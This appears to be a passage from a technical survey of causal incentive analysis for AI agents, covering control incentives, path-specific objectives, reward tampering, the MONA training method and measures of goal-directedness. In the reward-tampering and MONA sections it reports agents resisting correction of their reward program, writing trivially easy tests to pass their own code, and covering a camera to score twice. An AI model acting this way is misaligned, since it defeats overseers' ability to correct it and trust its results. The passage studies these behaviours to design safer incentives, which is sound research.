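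The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of these researchers, lists a 2022 result by Ashurst and others that an objective can encourage unfair predictions even when the training labels are completely fair. Response incentives can also be desirable. For example, a designer would want an AI system to have one for its shutdown button.

### Control

A variable has value of control if the agent would do better by choosing how that variable behaves. Formally, the agent picks a new function g for X, which may use only X's existing parents, along with its policy π:

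max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g]

The graphical test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. Only directed paths count because influence, unlike information, cannot travel against an arrow. A path through a nonrequisite information link does not count, because the agent can ignore the information that link carries.

If the recommender could set agitation, it would agitate every user and show the calm post, for 0.7 clicks. If it could set user types, it would make every user type 1 and show the calm post, also for 0.7. But no post changes a user's type, so the recommender can't do the second. In a plain account of the theory, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would value control of the weather, and of the forecast to make it more accurate, but his sprinkler affects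 neither.

An instrumental control incentive exists only where the agent has influence as well as a use for it. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but X takes the value it would have had under some decision d. Call the resulting utility U(X_d). X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent observes. One way to picture this is to give the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

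The recommender's optimal policy is to show the inflammatory post, which gets 0.54 clicks. If agitation stayed at the level the calm post produces, the inflammatory post would get 0.36. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on agitation, and the difference of 0.18 is the natural indirect effect calculated earlier.

The test for an instrumental control incentive on X is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If the decision cannot affect X, setting X to its value under d changes nothing. If X cannot affect utility, the change to X makes no difference. One definition of intention leads to the same test. An optimal agent may always disturb a variable that does not affect its utility, but it has no instrumental control incentive on that variable, so the incentive does not cover side effects.

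For the recommender that sees nothing about its users, the four properties come out as follows.

| Property | User type | Agitation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | yes (0.58 against 0.54) | not defined, downstream of the post |
| Response incentive | no | no |
| Value of control | yes (0.70 against 0.54) | yes (0.70 against 0.54) |
| Instrumental control incentive | no | yes (0.36 against 0.54) |

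Once the recommender can observe user types, User type also has a response incentive, because the only policy that reaches 0.58 shows different posts to different types.

### What the arrows can prove

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever a graph has no suitable path, the incentive is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if, whenever a graph does have such a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. Completeness means that no test using the arrows alone can correctly rule out the incentive in more graphs.

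To prove completeness for value of information, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which the agent does worse without X. Showing that X and utility vary together would not be enough, because the best achievable utility might be the same with or without X. An earlier test by Nielsen and Jensen (1999), read literally, treats the observation being tested as already known, and so would wrongly find that high school has no value of information in the grade example.

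A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but not whether the actual system has it or how strong it is. For example, if both posts agitated exactly the same users, the recommender would have no instrumental control incentive on agitation. An analyst who knew only which variables might affect which would still draw the same diagram.

An incentive may be present without leading to the feared behaviour. Suppose agitation added only 0.01 clicks instead of 0.3. The calm post would then get 0.402 clicks and the inflammatory one 0.308, so an optimal recommender would keep users calm. Agitation would still carry an instrumental control incentive, because holding it at the level the inflammatory post produces would raise the calm post's clicks to 0.408. The inflammatory post wins only if agitation adds more than about 0.17 clicks, and a graph doesn't show how many clicks agitation adds.

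The tests are therefore most useful for ruling incentives out. Everitt and colleagues show how a designer could rule out a recommender's incentive to manipulate its users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of the clicks it receives. Then no path runs from the recommender's choice through the user's opinions to its reward. But if the training data came from users whose opinions had been shifted by earlier posts, the predictions would include the effect of that shift. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if the user had seen it alone.

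### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this kind of repair. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, because nobody wants to specify which beliefs a recommender should promote. The price of an asset is another, since deliberately moving it may be illegal. They remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate state instead of rewarding good values of it.

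The agent maximises only the part of its action's effect that does not pass through the delicate state Z. Up to a constant, this means scoring each action a by

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where Z(ā) is the value that Z would have had under a default action ā. With the calm post as the default, the recommender's calm post scores 0.46 and its inflammatory post 0.36. The calm post wins.

Designers can estimate Z(ā) in three ways. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy. If they can't, they can use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or assume it keeps its present value. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

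The first experiment is a small grid world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person in and earns 10. If the reward is instead calculated as though the person were still on the path, the short route earns nothing, so the optimal agent takes the long route and earns 1.

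The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. Sometimes it knocked the person into the river by accident, and afterwards it took the short way, since the person was no longer there to be used. Its average reward was 1.43. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, this erratic agent averaged 0.9, against −1 for the ordinary agent. It responds to the person's position without trying to change it. (Whether that is good conduct towards someone in a river is a separate matter.)

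The second experiment used a simulated content platform with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who got good recommendations became more active, which the researchers counted as fair. All users also became more interested in whatever they saw, and the researchers treated these preferences as delicate. A population of small neural networks made the recommendations, and the best-scoring networks periodically replaced the worst. Scoring them with the delicate state held at a baseline reduced the drift in preferences. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15% longer. All three baselines worked about equally well, with the simulated default policy slightly ahead.

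Preferences still drifted. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because users came to like whatever it showed them, and accurate recommendations sped this up. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. For example, if the two-post recommender got the extra 0.1 clicks from the inflammatory post instead of the calm one, the inflammatory post would have the higher path-specific score, 0.46 to 0.36. The recommender would then show it and agitate eight users in ten as a side effect.

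The method also requires designers to have a causal graph, observe the delicate state at least partially (which is difficult for beliefs), and make a moral judgement about what is delicate. Over several time steps, they need a simulator or strong assumptions as well. Experiments cannot measure the effect in this case because the rest of the environment is a "recanting witness", meaning that it has to pass on the new action's consequences to the reward but the default action's consequences to the delicate state.

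### Reward tampering

An agent that can influence its own reward process may find this easier than doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) represents the program that computes the reward as a variable in the diagram. If the agent's action can change that program, the diagram has a path from the action through the program to later rewards, and tampering may be worthwhile.

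The example is a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward program initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the program. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on them.

| How the agent plans | What an optimal agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
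| Judges the future by its present reward program, and expects later changes to alter its behaviour | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward program, and plans as if it will always follow it | lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Uses the program that would have resulted from a safe policy of going to the user and staying there | collects diamonds |

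The second agent gains nothing from higher reward under a new program, but it has a reason to keep the old program and resist correction, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. For the third agent, the diagram has no path from its action through later reward programs to the quantity it maximises, so the agent neither resists nor seeks correction.

These results depend on assumptions, which the diagram represents as missing arrows. One is that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. This could fail if others can read the program, because the agent might then rewrite it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. The fourth agent still has an incentive to find out what the corrected program would be, and the researchers point out that it could do so by forcefully interrogating the user.

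Tampering with the program's inputs is a different problem. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's internal estimate of where the diamonds are. An agent that ignores possible changes to how it forms beliefs has no incentive to corrupt that estimate, but the remedy works only if the reward program can interpret the estimate correctly.

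In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the same analysis to training language-model agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so the agent has instrumental control incentives on all later states and rewards. Their method rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. They prove that this removes those incentives, provided the overseer's judgement does not depend on what actually happens next. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

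In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for writing valid, correct tests and for passing them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. This earned a high measured reward but a low score on independent tests. Training with the new method produced a lower measured reward but better performance on the independent tests.

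In another experiment, an agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block falling. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera and then scored twice, while an agent trained on one step at a time did not.

These results fit the diagrams, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the method has limits. An agent may still pursue multi-step tricks because of other parts of its training. The method also does not prevent single-step tricks, such as writing code that detects the expected tests and prints stored answers, and it gives up good strategies whose value the overseer does not recognise.

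### How far the predictions reach

The most common doubt about incentive analysis is that trained agents need not be optimal. The agent that followed the floor in the sand-and-grass maze is consistent with the definitions, though it looks like a counterexample. In its two training layouts, following the floor and following the reward both score the maximum. Some optimal policies ignore the floor and others ignore the reward's position, so neither has a response incentive. The second agent trained on all four combinations of floor and reward, where only the reward's position has a response incentive, and it did follow the reward. A designer who had checked this in advance would have known to mix the layouts.

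The designer could not have used the analysis to predict which of the two cues the first agent would learn, and a real agent may also perform worse than an optimal one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues reply that incentives matter more as agents get better at finding ways to get reward, and that a design with no incentive to tamper will not acquire one as the agent becomes more capable. This is a fair defence of the method as a guide to what training rewards, but the absence of an incentive is still not evidence that a particular agent lacks the behaviour.

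Critics can also object that the modeller determines the answer by choosing the graph. Past data cannot always correct a wrong choice. If the inflammatory post agitated every user and the calm post none, the records would fit both a graph in which agitation causes clicks and one in which the post causes them directly. Only the first graph has an instrumental control incentive on agitation. To tell them apart, someone would have to change agitation without changing the post. Designers can be sure of the arrows that follow from their own choices, but much less sure of those that run through users' minds. Drawing the graph at least lets others dispute its assumptions, such as the assumption that nobody else can read the reward program, which a designer could easily overlook.

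### Several decisions and several agents

The definitions above cover one decision by one agent. For longer tasks, an analyst can treat the whole policy as a single decision or hold every decision but one fixed. The first approach doesn't show which step an incentive belongs to. The second is safe only if the other decision-makers would not adapt to the change under study.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues show how the single-decision test fails for an actor-critic system, a common design in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which depends directly on the action. No path runs from the action through the state of the world to that score, so the test finds no incentive to control the state. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, which does depend on the state, so the actor behaves as if it wanted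 to control the state.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that, for one agent with several decisions, a test from 2000 is complete for value of information about variables in the environment. The proof assumes that the agent remembers enough of its earlier observations and choices.

Several agents call for a causal game, in which each has its own decisions and utilities. Hammond and colleagues add a mechanism variable for every variable in the game, which stands for how that variable depends on its causes. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the agent's rule for choosing. Arrows between these variables show whose rule depends on whose, and they may form loops, since each agent's best rule can depend on the other's. (Experiments on mechanism variables can also help to find out which variables are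 decisions in the first place.)

Such loops can have several solutions. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) use a game in which a defender has threatened to retaliate if attacked. The defender either means it or is bluffing, and the adversary either attacks or does not. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the adversary's.

| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
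|---|---|---|
| Defender means it | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Defender is bluffing | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If neither player randomises, this game has two: the defender is not bluffing and the adversary holds back, or the defender is bluffing and the adversary attacks. Since the adversary attacks in only one of them, Hammond and colleagues ask what is true in every equilibrium, or in at least one.

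Suppose someone forces the defender to carry out its threat if attacked. If the adversary knows this before choosing, it holds back in every equilibrium. If it doesn't know and has already decided to attack, both sides lose 1,000. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where agents know about some interventions but not others, and uses it to study taxes and reward schemes.

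To use these models, the analyst needs a graph, every agent's utilities, and an assumed principle by which the agents choose. Vonk and colleagues find that practical applications remain limited, and that researchers often avoid such models because they are hard to understand and implement. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) turns an ordinary structural causal model into a game whose moves are interventions on the agents' variables, and uses Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause to work out the effects.

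*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* adapts the SCIM to model a single agent over a long period. It adds limits on the agent's choices, such as a budget, and allows input variables with no function or probability distribution of their own. A modeller can use these inputs to join two models at shared "bridge" variables, or to repeat one model each period, with its outputs feeding the next period's inputs.

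Joining models can also make them easier to solve. If the later decisions and the information available to them d-separate the bridge from the later utilities, the analyst can solve the later part for each value of the bridge and then solve the earlier part. With 1,000 possible policies in each part and ten bridge values, that takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million.

This framework also relaxes part of the optimality assumption. Analysts usually assume that an agent with incomplete information keeps a perfect summary of everything it has observed. Here memory is a variable, and in one example the agent decides how precisely to remember its past income and pays more for greater precision. An optimal agent in such a model can forget things, and the diagram shows why. The framework does not yet cover multiple agents or include versions of the four incentive tests.

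## What counts as an agent with a goal

Anyone who draws an influence diagram must first decide which variable is a decision and which is a utility. A wrong choice can mislead. For the actor-critic system, a plausible diagram wrongly showed no incentive to control the state of the world. It would be safer to test by experiment whether a system contains an agent and what that agent's goal is.

Overlapping groups of researchers have proposed two definitions of an agent with a goal. Both build on Dennett's intentional stance, and *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) describes the shared idea as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox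 and colleagues, 2024) defines goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts what a system does.

### Agents as systems that adapt

According to Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Getting the cheese is worth 1.

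- Going right gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.
- Going left gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if the ice gets so slippery that p = 0.25, because a mouse that wants to end up on the right then has to set off left. If both change, going right is best again.

The mouse can adapt only if it can learn about the change, for instance through repeated trials under the new conditions. The change must also be large enough to alter which choice is best. With q = 0.6, going right still gives 0.55, against 0.45 for going left, so even a perfectly rational mouse would still go right. An experimenter who tried only this change might conclude that the mouse doesn't care about cheese.

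### Finding the decision and the utility

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure by borrowing the mechanism variables of causal games. In the mouse example, p is the mechanism for the mouse's position, q is the mechanism for getting the cheese, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. A mechanised causal graph is one that includes the mechanisms and the arrows between them.

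The first algorithm finds the arrows by taking two variables at a time, holding all the rest fixed, and checking whether changing one of the pair changes the other. The mouse's policy responds to both p and q, but neither of them responds to any other variable.

These arrows don't yet distinguish the cheese, which the mouse wants for itself, from its position, which is only a means of getting the cheese. The algorithm therefore runs two further tests on each arrow from a mechanism to a policy, and calls the arrow "terminal" if it passes both:

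1. The policy still responds to the mechanism when the mechanism's variable no longer affects anything downstream.
2. The policy stops responding when the choice itself no longer affects anything downstream.

To apply the first test to the mouse's position, we set q = 0.5, so that the mouse has a 0.5 chance of finding cheese wherever it ends up. The ice then makes no difference to that chance, so the mouse has no reason to adapt to p, and the arrow from p fails the test. The arrow from q passes automatically because nothing is downstream of the cheese. For the second test, we set p = 0.5, so that the mouse ends up on a random side whatever it chooses. It then stops adapting to q, so the arrow from q passes this test too and is terminal.

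A second algorithm turns these labels into an influence diagram. It classifies a variable as a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and as a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. This makes the mouse's choice the decision, the cheese the utility, and position a chance variable. A third algorithm converts an influence diagram back into a mechanised graph.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally under every intervention and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. Agents must also have separate utilities that their own decisions can affect. If a human and a robot share a utility, the procedure labels them as one agent. It can also miss one of two agents if each affects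 only the other's payoff.

The mechanised graph also revealed a gap in the graphical incentive tests, which the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks had passed. If the predicting model learned from past users, a change in how posts affect opinions would change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram omits this route because the route runs between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only when no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism.

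### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as anything designed to do so. It is not an agent, because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe.

A thermostat is harder to classify. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, while the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

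They treat most policies trained by reinforcement learning in the same way, because the network stops changing when training ends. Agent B from the sand-and-grass maze, for example, goes to the reward wherever the experimenters put it, but it does this by applying one unchanged policy to different observations, not by adapting. If someone reversed its controls, it would presumably walk away from the reward. Retraining it with the controls reversed would produce a different policy, so agent B and its training process together count as an agent.

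Which variable counts as a decision or a utility also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer itself becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that decisions and utilities exist only relative to a choice of variables.

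### Adapting within a prompt

A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, which suggests that it too is an agent only together with its training. However, it can respond to a change described in its prompt or discovered through earlier attempts in the same conversation. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences. They note that such changes are easy to explain to people in ordinary language, and one can explain them to a language model in the same way.

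An appendix to their paper shows how this could work formally. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward, and its rule for choosing in round two depends on what happened in round one. If we leave the events of round one out of the graph and treat the two rounds as repetitions of one game, the graph has a terminal arrow from the reward's mechanism to the rule for choosing. The algorithm therefore counts as an agent, although nobody rewrote its code between rounds.

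A language model that makes several attempts at a task within one conversation has the same structure. If each attempt is in a new conversation with no record of the others, the arrow disappears. So the same weights can count as an agent over a long conversation but not over a series of separate ones.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran an experiment close to this test. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids written as text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, it collected the key in 17% of runs. Most of its key-fetching therefore depended on the key being useful, whereas the small network in the key-door experiment fetched the key whether the door was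 open or closed.

The useless key still influenced the model's moves. Of the moves that did not lead efficiently to the goal, 75% went towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

The objection that the model, like agent B, was only applying a fixed rule to a new input could also be made about a person, if the input is everything the person has ever experienced. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, raised this kind of problem in a comment on the forum summary *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022). The definition works once somebody has divided the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables, but Carey doubted that a physical system has an objectively correct division.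 He asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy.

Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution as a thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them. By that standard, a language model is a proper agent to the extent that it can adapt within its context. He also pointed to the bandit appendix for a natural way to divide the variables, and said the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, whether or not anyone could run the algorithms in practice.

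### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues do not use mechanism variables. They point out that a causal diagram of the same mouse can include these variables or leave them out, and that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in one diagram but not the other. They instead treat a goal as a hypothesis about behaviour and score it by how much better it predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

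To make predictions, they need a model of how something with that goal would act. Assuming perfect behaviour would be too strict, because a single mistake would refute it. Instead, for each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This "maximum entropy" policy builds in the goal and the level of success, and as little else as possible. For a single choice, it has the form

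π_β(d) = exp(β E[U | d]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′])

When β is zero, the policy is completely random. As β rises, it concentrates on the best actions, and a negative β favours the worst ones. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of an observed policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, Pa_D is what the system observes before each one, and |D| is the number of options. (The general definition takes the maximum over all the maximum entropy policies, which for single choices and standard reinforcement-learning problems amounts to choosing β.)

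Suppose the mouse on the ice goes right 90% of the time.

1. Going right is worth 0.70 and going left 0.30, so the model predicts "right" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.4β)).
2. The best fit makes this probability 0.9, which requires 0.4β = ln 9, or β ≈ 5.5.
3. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325.
4. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693.
5. The difference, about 0.37, is the mouse's score.

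A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. The score measures how strongly the mouse's choices support a cheese-seeking model over coin-flipping. If a mouse goes right in nine of ten choices, the fitted cheese-seeking model makes those choices about 40 times as likely as coin-flipping does.

Rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. A mouse that goes left 90% of the time also scores 0.37, since consistently avoiding cheese is as predictable as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

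A clockwork toy that always turns right would score 0.69 on the ice, more than the real mouse. But if the experimenter puts the cheese on a random side in plain view, the toy's score falls to 0, because the toy is as likely to turn away from the cheese as towards it. The same calculation works for the two sand-and-grass agents if we use the probabilities that Déletang and colleagues measured and treat the end of the maze that the agent reaches as a single choice.

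| System and supposed goal | Would it adapt? | Score in the original setting | Score after randomising the goal's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwork toy, cheese | no | 0.69 | 0 |
| Maze agent A, reward | only with its training | 0.64 | about 0 |
| Maze agent B, reward | only with its training | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The score therefore separates goals from coincidences only if the experimenter varies the situation. MacDermott and colleagues say the main drawback of their measure, compared with *Discovering Agents*, is that it depends on a particular set of situations, and they suggest applying it to data from interventions. With such data, the score distinguishes agent A from agent B, which the test of adaptation does not do for frozen policies.

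### Unknown goals

Someone who suspects that a recommender is trying to influence its users may not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues handle this by choosing target variables, such as the users' preferences, and taking the highest score over all utility functions of those variables.

They prove that if some set of variables blocks every path between an agent's decisions and its final target, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to wait for the distant outcome. In their words, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow.

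The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks from the top left corner to the top right while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff along the top row. In one experiment, the goal was enlarged from one square to four, and an optimal agent's score was computed each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
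| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first column mostly falls because a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of only those squares predicts its path better. The search for the best reward trains a neural network and can miss it, which is presumably why 34.3 is below 37.8 in the first row.

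In the other experiment, agents acted at random for some share of their steps. With 10% random steps, the actual reward scored only 2.4, while the best alternative reward scored 26.1. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The first drop seems too steep for an agent that still acts well nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that maximum entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these agents' random steps were as likely to go towards the cliff as anywhere else.

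These experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems. The choice of target can also make the score meaningless. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. A strongly goal-directed system may also get a low score if the evaluator leaves out the variable the system pursues.

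### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), the philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. The definitions provide better answers to some parts of their argument than to others.

**Absent and unreachable goals.** If a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none, every strategy is equally good, so wandering at random is as "optimal" as searching. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, under the definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. Their other examples are a stone that wants cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that gets sucked into a black hole whichever way it goes.

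The formula, however, gives every policy a score of 0 when all policies have the same expected utility, because the only maximum entropy policy is then the random one. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example, but say that the result for the black hole depends on how one draws the model. But the black hole example scores 0 even if the diagram has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its fate, as long as both choices have the same expected utility.

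A grid without cheese is a poor test of whether the mouse is interested in cheese, so a score of 0 there doesn't show that it has no interest. *Discovering Agents* proposes adding cheese, letting the mouse learn that it is there, and seeing whether its policy changes.

**Granularity.** Any description of a goal can be made more specific, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide how specific the right one is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If it wants any cheese, it is still unclear whether it would accept cream cheese, or cheese that it can only eat tomorrow.

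Experiments can answer many of these questions one at a time. Replacing the cheese with cream cheese distinguishes two of the goals, and in CliffWorld the measure is higher for a narrow goal than for a broad one. But there are always more descriptions than experiments, and goals that lead to the same behaviour in every available test remain indistinguishable. This part of the objection stands, and it matters for safety because two such goals may lead to different behaviour in an untested situation.

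**Several agents.** Suppose two mice smell the same cheese, watch each other and choose at the same moment. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the resulting graph has loops, which the single-agent measure does not allow. To avoid the loops, an analyst has to model the situation as a game, assume that the mice either compete or cooperate, and do calculations that grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

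The example causes part of this problem, because mice that choose simultaneously cannot see each other's current choice. Mechanised graphs permit the remaining loops, which are between the mice's policies. An analyst can also score one mouse while treating the other as part of its surroundings, provided the other's policy stays the same. The objection is stronger if both keep adapting. The amount of computation required is a real limit, and so is the fact that *Discovering Agents* cannot separate agents that share a utility.

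Rajcic and Søgaard argue that reading the goal from a network's internals may not avoid these problems, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse could reliably find cheese while representing only something yellow.

They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into two groups is hardly pursuing a goal, and the failure may only reflect the choice of classifier, as they acknowledge.

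**Objectivity.** Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it, not a property of the system alone. Their title suggests more disagreement than there is, since Kenton and colleagues say that decisions and utilities depend on the choice of variables, and MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

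But a measurement can depend on a frame of reference, as speed does, and still be objective within that frame. Once two analysts agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the situations to test, they should get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard mainly ask that people state the assumptions behind the measures, and don't call the measures themselves misguided. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Someone would still have to decide what to simulate and what to count, and they concede that the simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for AI agents.

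### Willingness and capability

Both definitions have trouble with an agent that tries hard and fails. A clumsy agent can look as if it lacks a goal, when it lacks only the skill to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

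GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random])

R_π is the model's result on a task, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_best is the best result achievable with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model just to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured every block that carefully.

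Suppose four blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.35 cm, its score is (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.75.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted four such tasks: gathering information, thinking through possible arrangements, carrying out a plan despite disruptions, and all of these combined. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

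Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers.

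Context length was not the main reason the three Gemini models fell short of their measured abilities on the undivided task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the undivided task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter made its results worse. Telling it to "really go for it" improved them somewhat, but they stayed well below what its measured abilities allowed.

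The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. All their tasks used blocks, however, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

A lack of willingness is only one possible explanation for a low score. A model may have the skill to measure a block but not realise how much the larger task depends on measuring it well. The researchers read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach, but on three of the four tasks they had to prompt the models not to settle for their first idea. The test covers only the goal stated in the prompt, but a model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short, and a low score for the tower could reflect that competing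 goal.

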